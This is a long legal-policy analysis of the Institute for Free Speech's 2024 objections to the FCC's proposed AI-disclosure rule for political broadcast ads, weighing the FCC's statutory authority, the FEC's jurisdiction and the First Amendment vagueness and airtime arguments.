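# The Institute for Free Speech's opposition to the FCC's 2024 proposal on AI in political ads

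## What the FCC proposed and who objected

In July 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses broadcasters and regulates cable and satellite, proposed that stations tell their audiences when a political ad contains material made with artificial intelligence. The vote was three to two on party lines, according to Communications Daily's *FCC Approves AI Political Ads NPRM on 3-2 Party Line Vote* (2024). Jessica Rosenworcel, the Democratic chairwoman, led the majority, and the two Republicans, Brendan Carr and Nathan Simington, dissented. On 19 September the Institute for Free Speech (the Institute), a nonprofit that advocates and litigates for First Amendment protection of political speech, sent the agency a ten-page letter asking it to drop the proposal.

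The FCC wanted stations to add one sentence of thirteen or fourteen words to certain ads and to keep a record of having done so. It did not propose a ban. The Institute argued that the agency lacked the power to require the sentence and that the rule would chill political speech even if the agency had that power.

### The two agencies and the disclaimers already in force

The FCC gets its powers from the Communications Act of 1934, which requires licensed stations to serve the public interest. Under the Act, a station that gives or sells time to one candidate must offer equal opportunities to that candidate's rivals, and it may not censor the candidates' ads. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers and civilly enforces federal campaign finance law, chiefly the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 (FECA). One of the main disputes was whether the FCC's plan intruded on the FEC's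 authority.

Federal political ads already carried disclaimers. FECA requires many ads to name whoever paid for them and to state clearly whether a candidate authorised them. The Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002 added "stand by your ad" statements, in which candidates say in their own voice that they approve the message and outside groups accept responsibility for its content. The Communications Act separately requires stations to announce who paid for sponsored material. These rules all concern the people behind an ad, and the FCC wanted to add a disclaimer about the use of AI to make its pictures and sound.

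The FCC began with a notice of proposed rulemaking, the usual first step towards a federal regulation. The agency publishes a draft rule with its reasons and questions, and the public comments. The commissioners then decide whether to adopt a final rule, which may differ from the draft and, unlike the draft, is binding.

Rosenworcel sent the draft to the other commissioners on 22 May 2024 and announced it the same day in the FCC's *Chairwoman Rosenworcel Unveils First Step in New AI Transparency Effort* (2024). The commissioners adopted the notice on 10 July by voting "on circulation", which lets each vote when ready instead of at a meeting. The agency released the notice on 25 July and declined to explain the delay to Communications Daily. The Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, published it on 5 August, which opened the comment period.

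### What a station would have had to do

When a station agreed to air a political ad, it would first have to tell the buyer about the disclosure rule and ask whether the ad contained AI-generated content. The FCC asked for comment on whether stations should have to ask this in writing, although its draft text already required that. A station could rely on the buyer's answer, and if the answer was no, it would have no further duty to its audience.

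The FCC did not settle what a station should do if the buyer never replied, or if a "credible third party" (a phrase it left undefined) reported AI-generated content that the buyer had not disclosed. It also did not settle how the duty would work for ads embedded in network or syndicated programmes, where the local station never deals with the buyer.

If the buyer said yes, the station would have to air an announcement immediately before or during the ad. The announcement would have to say "This message contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence," though one aired before the ad could begin with "The following message" instead. Radio stations would have to read it aloud, clearly and at an understandable speed. Television stations could either read it aloud or show it for at least four seconds in letters at least 4% of the picture's height. The FCC also asked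 whether television stations should have to do both, to help viewers with impaired sight or hearing, and what language the announcement should be in if the programme was not in English.

Finally, the station would place a notice with the same wording in its political file, its public online record of requests to buy political airtime. Stations must keep these entries for at least two years, so journalists or rival campaigns could later check which ads had carried the announcement. The FCC asked whether the on-air announcement would be enough by itself, and whether to limit both requirements to the 60 days before a primary and the 90 days before a general election.

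### Who and what the rule covered

The FCC's proposal applied mainly to radio and television stations. It would have placed the same duties on cable operators, satellite television providers and satellite radio licensees, but only for "origination programming", which is programming under the operator's exclusive control, not the broadcast signals it passes on. In its reply comments, the National Association of Broadcasters (2024), the stations' trade association, objected that this left out political advertising in most cable and satellite programming. The proposal also covered a small group of companies with permits to produce programmes in a US studio and send them to a foreign station whose signal reaches the United States. Under the detailed proposal, these permit holders would have to ask about AI content and announce it, but not keep a file.

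The draft covered a wider range of ads than federal campaign finance law does. It applied to ads by or on behalf of any legally qualified candidate for public office, including candidates in state races. It also applied to issue ads, which the FCC defined as paid political programming, not placed by or for a candidate, with a message "relating to any political matter or controversial issue of public importance". A group buying time to argue about a state abortion referendum would have had to answer the station's question, like a Senate candidate.

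The proposed rule did not cover online advertising. ABC News' *FCC pursues new rules for AI in political ads* reports that the FCC acknowledged it had no authority over streaming. A campaign could therefore run the same ad with the announcement on a local station and without it on a streaming service. Carr (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, called this result a "conflicting patchwork".

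Everything turned on the definition of AI-generated content, because it fixed which ads needed the sentence. The FCC had no definition of artificial intelligence of its own. It cited the one in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which describes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people, but it did not build that wording into the draft. It proposed instead to cover any image, audio or video that satisfied two conditions:

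- it "has been generated using computational technology or other machine-based system"; and
- it depicts an individual's appearance, speech or conduct, or an event, circumstance or situation.

The definition ended with two examples: voices made with AI that sound human, and actors made with AI that look human. These examples show what the FCC had in mind, but they do not narrow the rest of the definition, which does not require content to be realistic or misleading. Both supporters and opponents of the rule complained about the definition's breadth.

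### Why the FCC wanted it

The FCC's notice first listed the benefits of AI in political ads. A campaign could put a candidate's voice into several languages or produce a new ad quickly in the last days of a race, and cheap tools could help a poorly funded candidate compete with a rich one. The agency was worried about deepfakes, which it described as altered images, video or audio showing people doing or saying things they never did or said, or events that never happened. It also feared that someone might use AI to spread convincing falsehoods about when and where to vote. The agency acknowledged that deceptive political advertising is old and that campaigns had long doctored images with Photoshop, but it said realistic fakes had become faster, cheaper and easier to make, and harder for voters to detect.

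The FCC reasoned that broadcasters have a long-standing duty to take reasonable measures against false or misleading material on their stations, and that the political advertising rules exist to foster an informed electorate. It argued that telling people that an ad contains AI-generated content would serve both purposes while leaving them to judge the ad for themselves. Rosenworcel described this as a right to know, and denied that the rule was "about telling the public what is true and what is false". The agency expected the burden on stations to be modest, since asking a question and adding a fixed sentence take little work.

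The FCC also wanted a federal rule that would give every station the same duty. By the time of the notice, eleven states had passed laws on deepfakes in political ads or other campaign communications. Those laws varied widely, and some expressly exempted ads on broadcast stations.

The evidence of a problem on the airwaves was thin. The FCC wrote mostly about what AI could do, and had to ask commenters what share of political ads its rule would cover. Supporters offered real cases, but from other media. In its comment, *FCC Proposal on AI-Generated Content in Political Advertisements*, the consumer rights group Public Citizen cited a fake image of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci that Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign circulated on Twitter, and robocalls in which a cloned voice of President Biden discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. The National Association of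 Broadcasters told the FCC that there were "few, if any" examples of deepfake political ads on broadcast stations. Broadcasters had an interest in saying so, but the supporters' examples support that claim fairly well. The FCC's better argument was precautionary. It expected the use of AI in political ads to grow, and a rule adopted early would be in place when it did.

### The Institute and its letter

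Bradley Smith, a former chairman of the FEC, founded the Institute in 2005 as the Center for Competitive Politics, and it took its present name in 2017. It describes itself as a nonpartisan defender of the First Amendment freedoms of speech, assembly, press and petition. Smith, its chairman, and Gary Lawkowski, a senior fellow, signed the letter of 19 September. Much of their case rests on the idea that Congress put the FEC, Smith's former agency, in charge of regulating political ads.

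In the Institute for Free Speech's *Comments on Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), Smith and Lawkowski first argued that Congress never authorised the FCC to require such disclosures. They also argued that the definitions of AI-generated content and issue advertising were too broad and vague to satisfy the First Amendment. They faulted the FCC for considering the costs to small broadcasters but not to small campaigns and advocacy groups, and complained that another spoken disclaimer would take time from a 30-second radio ad.

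They took no position on whether AI in political ads needs regulating. They wrote that reasonable people may disagree about that, and that the decision belongs first to Congress.

### The other commenters

The FCC received more than 2,000 comments, according to Radio World's *Broadcasters Push Back Against AI Disclosure Proposal*. Many others besides the Institute objected to the proposal, including some who were not on the right.

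Broadcasters had the most direct stake of any opponents, since the duties would have fallen on them. Their association was polite about the FCC's aims but asked it to close the proceeding and let Congress take the lead. It argued that the agency had no authority over the advertisers who know how an ad was made, and that requiring a warning only on broadcast stations would push advertisers elsewhere. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2024), a free-speech group, urged the agency to retract the rules, arguing among other things that they would unconstitutionally compel speech. In its letter, the Institute complained of chilled speech and lost airtime. It did not argue that the rules would compel speech or that they would fail to cover online ads, though both arguments are easy to attribute to it because its allies pressed them so hard.

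Americans for Prosperity (2024), a free-market advocacy group, called the proposal "deeply concerning" and cited the FCC's remark that AI can help small campaigns reach larger audiences. The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), a bipartisan trade body, objected that the rule was too broad and missed the real problem, deception. The broadcasters' reply comments also list the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and TechFreedom, a technology policy group, among those who thought that the FCC lacked authority, that the rules would fail constitutional review, or both. The broadcasters themselves opposed the proposal, and their list combines the two objections, so it does not show which one the ACLU considered decisive.

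Public Citizen strongly supported the rule and had petitioned the FEC in 2023 to apply the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation to deceptive AI content in campaign ads. But it asked the FCC to narrow its definition to content that AI had mainly generated or significantly edited, because it feared the announcement would otherwise appear on nearly every ad. Public Knowledge, a communications policy group, also backed the rule but, according to the broadcasters, wanted it to apply only to "potentially deceptive" content.

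The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wanted the announcement to include more detail. EPIC (2024) argued that voters need to know how a campaign used AI. Under the FCC's draft, an ad with an AI-written jingle would carry the same announcement as an ad with a deepfake of an opponent.

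## Whether the FCC had the power to require AI disclosures

A federal agency can make binding rules only where Congress has given it the power to make them. The Institute put this objection ahead of its First Amendment arguments, since a rule that the FCC had no power to adopt would fail however well the agency drafted it. In their letter for the Institute for Free Speech, Smith and Lawkowski did not number the steps of the argument, but it comes down to four premises:

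1. Congress has written specific disclaimers for political ads into campaign finance law, and a specific list of what stations must keep in their political files into the Communications Act. Neither mentions AI, so Congress has excluded AI disclosures.
2. Section 303(r) of the Communications Act, the FCC's general rulemaking power, covers only rules that carry out some other provision of the Act, and no other provision concerns AI-generated content.
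3. The sections on licensing stations in the public interest do not fill this gap. They do not make the FCC a judge of truth in political ads, and the Act forbids stations to censor candidates.
4. Congress gave the enforcement of campaign disclaimers to the FEC, not the FCC.

Smith and Lawkowski concluded that only Congress could require the announcement or authorise an agency to require it. In its Federal Register notice, the FCC asked commenters whether it had the authority. Later in the notice, in an analysis of the effects on small businesses, it listed ten sections of the Act as authorising the rule.

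### What follows from Congress's silence

The argument from silence rests on a rule of interpretation called *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, which means that expressing one thing excludes others. If a museum's sign says that children and pensioners enter free, a forty-year-old visitor can infer that they have to pay. Smith and Lawkowski applied this rule to the "paid for by" and "stand by your ad" requirements, and thought the inference was even stronger for the political file. Section 315(e)(2) of the Communications Act lists seven kinds of information that a station must record, including the rate it charged, when the ad ran, which candidate or issue the ad concerned and who bought the time, but the list does not include the use of AI.

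The inference is weaker than they claimed. In *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal Co.* (2003), the Supreme Court limited the rule to cases where it is fair to suppose that Congress considered the missing item and meant to leave it out. Congress wrote the "stand by your ad" rules and the political-file list in 2002, when nobody was making campaign ads with generative AI, so its silence is poor evidence that it chose to exclude AI disclosures. The FCC had also required stations to keep public files on political airtime for about sixty years before Congress wrote that duty into the Act. But those files helped candidates use their statutory right to equal opportunities by showing what airtime their rivals had bought, and a notice about AI serves no comparable right.

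The Institute did not need to show that Congress's silence amounted to a prohibition. As the National Association of Broadcasters argued, an agency must show that Congress granted it a power, not merely that Congress never withheld it. The question is therefore whether any section of the Communications Act grants the FCC the power to require AI disclosures.

### The general rulemaking power

Section 303(r) of the Communications Act lets the FCC make rules that the public interest requires and that "may be necessary to carry out the provisions" of the Act. The Institute called the FCC's reliance on this section circular, because a rule made under it must carry out some other provision.

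The best authority for this reading is a case that the Institute did not cite. In 2000 the FCC voted three to two to require the larger cable and satellite companies and affiliates of the four big television networks to provide video description, a narration of the on-screen action for blind viewers. The film studios' trade association sued, and in November 2002 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck the rules down. Judge Harry Edwards's opinion in *Motion Picture Association of America, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (*MPAA v. FCC*), available on FindLaw, holds that the FCC must have power delegated elsewhere in the Act before it considers the public interest under section 303(r). Edwards added that Congress has been "scrupulously clear" when it wants the FCC to regulate programme content, because such rules raise First Amendment problems. The broadcasters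 relied on both points.

The video description case is close to the AI proposal but not identical. Congress had considered giving the FCC power over video description but dropped it from the bill, leaving only an instruction to write a report. The Communications Act reflects no similar decision about AI labels. Video description also required someone to write a second script and choose what to describe, whereas the FCC's AI announcement was a fixed sentence. Judge Karen Henderson, who agreed with the result, did not think even video description regulated content. But Edwards wrote for the majority that requiring anyone to add to a script is related to the programme's content, whether or not the rule is neutral. A compulsory sentence in or next to a 30-second ad fits that reasoning fairly well.

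The FCC had a possible way round the decision. Its lawyers had conceded in the earlier case that everything depended on section 1 of the Act, which concerns making communications services available to everyone, so the judges never ruled on the licensing sections. In 2024 the FCC invoked two of these, sections 307(a) and 309(a), which tell it to grant broadcast licences where doing so serves the public interest. It reasoned that a station's duties follow from this standard and that section 303(r) lets it write those duties down as rules. The National Association of Broadcasters acknowledged that the Supreme Court had upheld limits on media ownership in 1978 partly on this basis, but argued that rules about who may hold a licence are very different from rules about the contents of a customer's political ad. The charge of circularity is therefore a little unfair, because the FCC did name other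 provisions, but it still had to show that they authorised the disclosure requirement.

On 28 June 2024, twelve days before the commissioners adopted the notice, the Supreme Court made it harder for the FCC to defend its claim of authority. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* overruled the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had since 1984 accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now determine the best reading themselves. The Institute did not mention the decision, but the broadcasters relied on it, and Communications Daily (2024) quoted TechFreedom's warning that the FCC should expect "less deference in the eventual cases challenging these rules".

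*Loper Bright* made less difference than it may seem. The FCC lost *MPAA v. FCC* while *Chevron* was still good law, because the D.C. Circuit held that an agency earns no deference until it shows that Congress delegated the power. After *Loper Bright*, the FCC could no longer fall back on the argument that "public interest" was vague enough to cover AI labels and that judges should accept its reading.

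The Free State Foundation (2024), a free-market think tank, went further and invoked the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides matters of vast economic or political significance. The broadcasters made a similar argument, citing the proposal's scale. They counted nearly 8.8 million files on political ads in the stations' online records, about 727,000 of them from the 2024 election cycle. The Institute quoted two leading cases on the doctrine, *West Virginia v. EPA* and *Biden v. Nebraska*, but did not argue that the AI rule was a major question. That restraint seems wise, because *Biden v. Nebraska* concerned the cancellation of about $430 billion in student debt, while the broadcasters' count measures how often stations would have to ask about AI, not how much would depend on the answer. The doctrine could apply only if a court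 treated the regulation of campaign speech as significant in itself.

The FCC's case was even weaker for cable operators. The agency conceded that section 303(r) does not apply to them and asked whether section 315 or another provision could take its place. Another obstacle, which Edwards mentioned in the opinion, is a statute that bars federal agencies from imposing requirements on the content of cable services unless the Act expressly provides for them.

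### Truth, labels and censorship

The FCC linked AI labels to the public interest by citing broadcasters' long-standing duty to try to eliminate false or misleading material. It gave its contest rules, which forbid stations to mislead the public about their own contests, as an example of what this duty could support. The agency had adopted those rules under section 303(r) and other general provisions.

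The National Association of Broadcasters replied that the duty came from a 1960 policy statement about rigged quiz shows and secret payments for airplay, and that an agency cannot create a power by citing its own old policy. It also distinguished contests, where the station describes its own competition, from political ads, where someone else is speaking. This is a good distinction because a station that lies about a prize is itself deceiving its audience, whereas it has no right to change a candidate's ad.

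The Institute also relied on section 315(a), which says that stations have "no power of censorship" over candidates' ads. Smith and Lawkowski inferred that Congress did not want the FCC or its licensees to act as "arbiters of truth in the political arena". The inference is persuasive for candidate ads, since a duty to eliminate false material can hardly apply to ads that a station may not censor. It is much less persuasive for issue ads, which section 315(a) does not protect and which a station may refuse.

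The FCC could also answer that it was not proposing to judge whether ads were true. The announcement requirement would have depended on how the ad was made, so it would have applied to an honest ad with AI-generated pictures but not to a dishonest one with real footage. However, distancing the rule from policing falsehood would also weaken the support the FCC could draw from a duty about falsehood.

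A station following the FCC's rule would have aired the whole ad and added a sentence whose wording it could not choose, so the rule would not have given it the power to censor. Stations already announce who paid for candidates' ads, and no one treats that as censorship. The Institute did not claim that an AI label would be censorship, and used section 315(a) only as evidence of what Congress wanted.

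The broadcasters argued that the label itself would violate section 315(a). They cited *Becker v. FCC* (1996), in which the D.C. Circuit read that section as forbidding even indirect interference with candidates' speech. The court overturned an FCC decision that had given stations some discretion, to protect children, over when to show candidates' ads with pictures of aborted foetuses. The broadcasters argued that a label would also interfere, by making viewers suspicious of the ad. According to their comment, the FCC addressed this objection only in a footnote, which cited a 1990 staff notice permitting neutral disclaimers, such as a statement that the views in an ad are not necessarily the station's. The broadcasters replied that an AI label is not neutral, since one candidate might have to carry it while a rival did not.

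This is a fair criticism of the FCC's analogy, but it does not make the label a form of censorship. The stations in *Becker* had discretion to treat an ad differently because of what it showed, which they would not have had under the AI rule.

### The sections on political ads and sponsorship

If the licensing sections were too general, the FCC needed more specific authority. It asked about section 315(d), which lets it make rules to carry out section 315, and section 315(e), which creates the political file. The agency itself noted that section 315 imposes programming duties only for candidate ads, so it might not support requiring announcements on issue ads. Section 315 therefore gave the FCC more support for rules on candidate ads than on issue ads, even though the ban on censorship applies only to candidate ads. The broadcasters objected more broadly that the power to carry out section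 315 does not include the power to add to it.

The FCC had a somewhat stronger case for requiring the notice in the political file than the on-air announcement, because section 315(e) is about records. But the seven-item list counts against the FCC here, even if Congress never thought about AI when it wrote the list.

Section 317, which requires stations to announce who paid for a broadcast, was the closest model for the proposal because it already made stations seek information from sponsors and pass it on to the audience. The National Association of Broadcasters argued that section 317 concerns only who sponsors an ad, not what the ad contains. It also cited a 2022 decision in which the D.C. Circuit threw out an FCC requirement that broadcasters check sponsors' identities in government databases. The court held that the section requires stations only to be diligent in getting information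 from their employees and sponsors. The FCC would have struggled to derive a different duty from section 317 if it could not add a database search to the duty Congress had written there.

A court would probably have ruled that the FCC lacked the authority to require AI disclosures. The agency's best argument combined section 303(r) with the licensing standard, but Congress had not clearly authorized a rule about the content of political ads, and such a rule was harder to defend without that authorization after *MPAA v. FCC* and *Loper Bright*.

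### Whether the field belonged to the FEC

On 3 June 2024, before the FCC's draft was public, Sean Cooksey, the Republican chairman of the FEC, wrote to Rosenworcel to object. He warned that parts of her plan would invade his agency's exclusive jurisdiction and "sow chaos" in campaigns, and asked her to delay any new rule until after the November election (Federal Election Commission, 2024). He argued that FECA gives the FEC exclusive power over the Act's civil enforcement, and that in 1988 the D.C. Circuit stopped another agency from imposing its own requirements on political disclaimers. The Institute later adopted both arguments.

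Three days later Weintraub, the FEC's Democratic vice chair, wrote to Rosenworcel in support. She argued that no single agency could deal with every aspect of AI in elections, and that rulemakings by the FCC and the FEC could complement each other (Weintraub, 2024).

Cooksey and Weintraub also disagreed about the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act (BCRA), which Rosenworcel had cited as giving the FCC authority over political advertising. Cooksey replied that the "sole provision" of BCRA relating to the FCC requires it to compile information that the FEC may need about certain ads. Weintraub pointed to another provision, section 315(b)(2) of the Communications Act. Under that section, a federal candidate can lose the right to a station's lowest rate if the candidate's ad refers to an opponent but doesn't include a statement that the candidate approved it.

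Cooksey was wrong about the sole provision. As Weintraub said, BCRA gave the FCC a role in some ad statements, but that role is narrow. Section 315(b)(2) sets a condition for a discount and, as the National Association of Broadcasters noted, does not let the FCC require disclosures from stations. Weintraub left it to Rosenworcel to interpret the FCC's powers under the Communications Act.

The proposal's opponents rely on a single sentence in their use of the 1988 case, *Galliano v. United States Postal Service*. Ginsburg (1988) wrote the opinion for a three-judge panel five years before she joined the Supreme Court. In 1983 and 1984 an independent political committee had mailed more than 200,000 letters asking for money for "Americans for Phil Gramm in '84". Gramm, a congressman running for the Senate, feared that the letters were misleading his supporters and diverting their donations. The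 Postal Service found the letters deceptive under an old law against obtaining money through the mail by false representations. It based this finding on the group's name, its disclaimers and its claim to have raised over half a million dollars for candidates in 1982, and it ordered the local postmaster to return donors' replies to them.

Ginsburg held that the Postal Service could not act on the name or the disclaimers. Congress had set out in FECA what groups soliciting political contributions must disclose about their names and sponsorship, and groups that complied had a "safe haven" from further demands. She called the FEC the "exclusive administrative arbiter" of their names and disclaimers. The Institute quoted that sentence in full, but Cooksey shortened it and replaced the reference to fundraising groups with "political communications", which made the holding sound broader than it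 was.

Neither quoted the next sentence, in which Ginsburg wrote that FECA does not limit the Postal Service's power over representations that FECA does not specifically regulate. She left the service free to pursue the claim about past fundraising, and saw no reason to think that FECA's silence "was meant to exempt uncovered statements from all regulation". The FEC had asked for no more than this. According to its summary of the case, *Galliano v. United States Postal Service*, it wanted the court to reverse the Postal Service only where the service had intruded on matters that FECA covers.

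An AI label is more like the fundraising claim than like the group's name and sponsorship. FECA does not regulate how ads are made, and it does not apply to many of the ads in the FCC's proposal, such as those for state candidates. Ginsburg tied the safe haven to names and sponsorship, and the disclaimers in the case were statements about who had authorised the letters. Opponents could still cite her remark that no other authority may place further constraints on "names and disclaimers", since an AI announcement is a disclaimer in the everyday sense.

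*Galliano* therefore does not bar the FCC from requiring AI labels, and Ginsburg's treatment of silence counts against the Institute's first premise. But the decision does not give the FCC any power to require them. The Postal Service could rely on a statute that expressly covered false representations, and the FCC had no comparable statute for political ads.

### What the Institute told the FEC

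Less than eight months before it wrote to the FCC, the Institute had responded to Public Citizen's petition by telling the FEC that the FEC also lacked authority. In the Institute for Free Speech's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), dated 31 January, Smith and Eric Wang, another senior fellow, argued that FECA's ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covers only pretending to speak for another candidate or party and raising money under false pretences. They argued that attributing invented words to an opponent is neither of these. It may be defamation, they wrote, but that is a matter for the courts.

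Public Citizen had suggested exempting ads that disclosed their use of AI. Smith and Wang replied that many speakers would avoid such a disclaimer because it would detract from their message. They added in a footnote that the FEC had no power to require one, and they called wider regulation of AI in campaigns "a matter only Congress may address".

In September 2024 the FEC declined to begin the rulemaking that Public Citizen wanted. Instead, it issued an interpretive rule, which explains how the agency reads existing law. The FEC explained that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a person uses. Cooksey had feared irreconcilable conflicts between the two agencies' rules, but the interpretive rule created no duty to disclose AI, so the FEC had no AI disclosure rule for the FCC to contradict.

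The Institute argued that neither the FEC nor the FCC had the power to require AI disclosures, and that Congress could give it to either or both, as Smith and Lawkowski said in their letter to the FCC. These conclusions are consistent, but the reasons for them are harder to reconcile. If FECA does not cover AI labels, as the Institute told the FEC, then an FCC rule requiring them would not enforce FECA, and the FEC's exclusive right to enforce that Act would be irrelevant. The Institute could answer that Congress meant FECA's list of disclaimers to be complete, so no agency may add to it. That would reconcile the two comments, but it goes further than Ginsburg's decision in *Galliano*. The Institute's argument that nothing in the Communications Act gave the FCC this power was stronger and did not depend on the FEC's role.

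At a Federalist Society debate on 7 October 2024, Smith gave a more political reason for caring which agency acts. He argued that parties turn to other agencies when the evenly divided FEC frustrates them. No party may hold more than three of the FEC's six seats, and adopting a rule takes four votes, so one party cannot regulate campaign speech there on its own. The FCC has no such safeguard, as its party-line vote on the AI proposal showed. This is a serious argument for leaving the subject to the FEC or Congress, but it is more about how Congress should divide authority between the agencies than about how it has done so.

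Chris Lewis, the president of Public Knowledge, replied in the debate that the two agencies' rules would complement each other. The FCC had taken the same view in its notice, noting that Public Citizen's petition concerned only federal candidates and their agents. Lewis's reply addresses the worry about duplication, but not whether Congress had authorised both sets of rules.

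## Whether the rule would have burdened political speech unlawfully

Even with authority from Congress, the FCC would have had to write a rule that satisfied the First Amendment. The Institute for Free Speech objected to the proposal's vagueness, its overbreadth and the airtime that would be lost. It did not argue that the rule was compelled speech, a term Cooksey had used in his letter to Rosenworcel, but FIRE and the broadcasters did.

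A rule is vague if ordinary people have to guess what it covers, and overbroad if it covers much more protected speech than its purpose justifies. A rule requiring the announcement on every ad edited with a computer would be overbroad but not vague, since every campaign would know it applied. Compelled speech is speech the government forces someone to say or carry, and even a clear and narrow rule can compel it.

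### What counted as AI-generated

The Institute argued that the proposed definition was either too broad to be useful or too unclear to follow. The draft covered images, audio and video "generated using computational technology", which Smith and Lawkowski took to include anything made or edited on a computer. That would put an announcement on nearly every ad, which would not help viewers pick out the ones made with new and potentially misleading tools. They inferred that the FCC must have meant something narrower, but argued that once the agency departed from its own wording, nobody could tell which ads needed the announcement.

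When the Institute quoted the FCC's proposed definition, it left out the closing words about lifelike AI voices and actors, which settle some of the Institute's examples. It asked whether AI satire would need the announcement. A parody that cloned a senator's voice plainly would, because the draft had no exemption for satire, so the objection there is to the rule's breadth, not its clarity. It is less clear whether a cartoon that nobody could mistake for a human actor would need the announcement.

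An exemption for satire would have created its own disputes. In 2026, New York Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI ad from a Republican campaign for governor because it lacked a label that state law requires on deceptive content. The Republican replied that the ad was satire, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026).

Smith and Lawkowski also asked about campaigns that change a photograph's colours or put a shadow over an opponent's face. If a designer does this by hand in ordinary software, an announcement that the ad contains AI-generated material would be false. A court would be reluctant to read an AI disclosure rule as requiring false announcements, so the literal reading is less natural than the Institute claimed.

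Their best example is a filter that uses AI to remove a candidate's wrinkles. The closing words about AI actors do not fit, because the picture still shows a real person. But software has generated part of the image, and the announcement refers to content generated "in whole or in part" by AI. The National Association of Broadcasters added that recent smartphones use AI to alter photographs whether or not the user realises it. A campaign could therefore give a station the wrong answer without knowing.

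The Institute's own method of interpretation could have helped the FCC here. Smith and Lawkowski argued that the examples after the word "including" in section 315(e) of the Communications Act narrow the general phrase before them. The FCC's examples of voices and actors also follow "including", so the same reasoning would seem to narrow the FCC's provision too, though lawyers usually read the word as introducing illustrations, not limits.

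The FCC called its definition "straightforward and simple to apply", but also invited alternatives, so it could have fixed the wording before adopting a rule. The broadcasters doubted that any definition based on technology would work. They pointed out that a rule limited to AI voices and actors would still cover an ad that showed AI-generated children on a playground while a narrator described a candidate's environmental policy. It would miss an ad that used AI to remove people from footage of a real event.

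Vagueness matters most when people can be punished for guessing wrong. The draft set no penalty for an ad buyer who answered wrongly, and stations could rely on the buyer's answer. The greater danger for campaigns was that rivals would use the uncertainty to file complaints or demand that stations take ads down, as the Institute and FIRE predicted. A cautious campaign could avoid this by always answering yes, but its ads would then have to carry the announcement.

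The airtime lost to the announcement also matters to the overbreadth argument. The FCC did not propose to ban any ad, so requiring an announcement on harmless ads would be unconstitutional only if the announcement itself burdened them too much. The lost airtime was the only such burden the Institute raised, and it left others to argue the rest.

### What counted as an issue ad

The Institute accepted that the definition of candidate ads was reasonably clear, but objected to "political matter" and "controversial issue" in the definition of issue ads. Smith and Lawkowski asked whether "political matter" matched the FEC's jurisdiction, which mostly concerns federal candidates, or the tax authorities' much wider notion of campaign activity. They argued that whether an issue is controversial depends on who is judging. They also objected to "relating to", noting that in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976)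 the Supreme Court upheld a reference to spending "relative to" a candidate only after narrowing it.

The Institute for Free Speech called the definition "idiosyncratic", but its main phrases were not new. As the FCC noted in the Federal Register, its sponsorship rule, 47 CFR 73.1212(e), already requires stations to keep records about paid "political matter" and discussion of "a controversial issue of public importance", so stations had experience applying both phrases. In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to broadcasting rules that used the second phrase, partly because earlier FCC decisions had made the rules more precise.

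The Institute also misquoted the draft. Smith and Lawkowski asked what a "controversial issue of national importance" was and whether a state referendum on abortion would qualify. The draft's wording was "public importance", which covers a state referendum fairly easily.

Familiar wording can still be unclear in borderline cases, and that matters more when a rule attaches an announcement to someone's ad than when it only adds an entry to a station's records. But this was the weaker of the Institute's two vagueness arguments.

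### How much of a radio ad would be left

Smith and Lawkowski complained that the FCC had not considered the combined length of all the statements in a 30-second radio ad. They gave no figures. The longer version of the AI announcement, beginning "The following message", has 14 words and takes 5.6 seconds at 150 words a minute, an ordinary pace for clear speech. That is 19% of the ad. The broadcasters estimated four to six seconds, or 13% to 20%.

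Suppose Ann Lee is running for the US Senate. "I am Ann Lee, a candidate for Senate, and I approve this message" has 13 words, and "Paid for by Lee for Senate" has six. An outside group has to say more, including an address such as its website. For a group called Citizens for Clean Rivers, the wording in the Institute's letter comes to 31 words, counting the website as four.

| 30-second federal radio ad | Existing statements | With the AI announcement |
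|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 19 words, 7.6 seconds (25%) | 33 words, 13.2 seconds (44%) |
| Outside group | 31 words, 12.4 seconds (41%) | 45 words, 18 seconds (60%) |

A faster reader, at 200 words a minute, would finish the group's statements in 13.5 seconds, which is still a substantial 45% of the 30-second ad. The FCC's proposal also required the AI announcement to be read at an understandable speed. At the slower pace, the statements in a 15-second candidate ad would leave less than two seconds for everything else.

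These figures apply only if the announcement uses time the advertiser has bought. The draft allowed stations to air it "immediately preceding or during" the ad, but did not specify whose time it would use. If a station read it before the ad in the station's own time, the candidate would keep the full 30 seconds. The FCC evidently considered this possibility, because it asked what it would cost stations to give up airtime they could otherwise sell.

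The broadcasters replied that stations sell advertising in fixed blocks. A two-minute break holds four 30-second ads, and adding even one announcement would make the break too long. Stations would have to sell fewer ads or put the announcement inside the ad, so the Institute's concern was realistic, though the draft did not make the loss of ad time inevitable.

Television ads would have lost less than radio ads, because a station could show the sentence silently, taking up part of the screen but no speaking time. The Institute's calculation therefore works for radio, but it would work for television only if the FCC had also required stations to read the sentence aloud, which it was considering.

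### The costs to campaigns

The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to examine how their rules would affect small entities, and the Institute also accused the FCC of ignoring campaigns and advocacy groups in that analysis. The FCC examined the effects on broadcasters, cable companies and satellite providers, and counted 11,088 of the 11,090 commercial radio stations as small. Smith and Lawkowski replied that many campaigns are small too, and that volunteers run many of them. They noted that the United States has nearly 520,000 elected officials, and expected many thousands of candidates to spend money checking their ads and answering rivals' accusations.

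This probably fails as a legal objection. In *Mid-Tex Electric Cooperative v. FERC* (1985), small electricity buyers complained that the federal energy regulator had considered a new rule's effects on utilities but not on their customers. The D.C. Circuit held that the Regulatory Flexibility Act requires an agency to analyse only the small entities that are subject to the rule. The FCC's draft placed its duties on stations and other carriers, and Smith and Lawkowski conceded that these "may be the group that is directly regulated".

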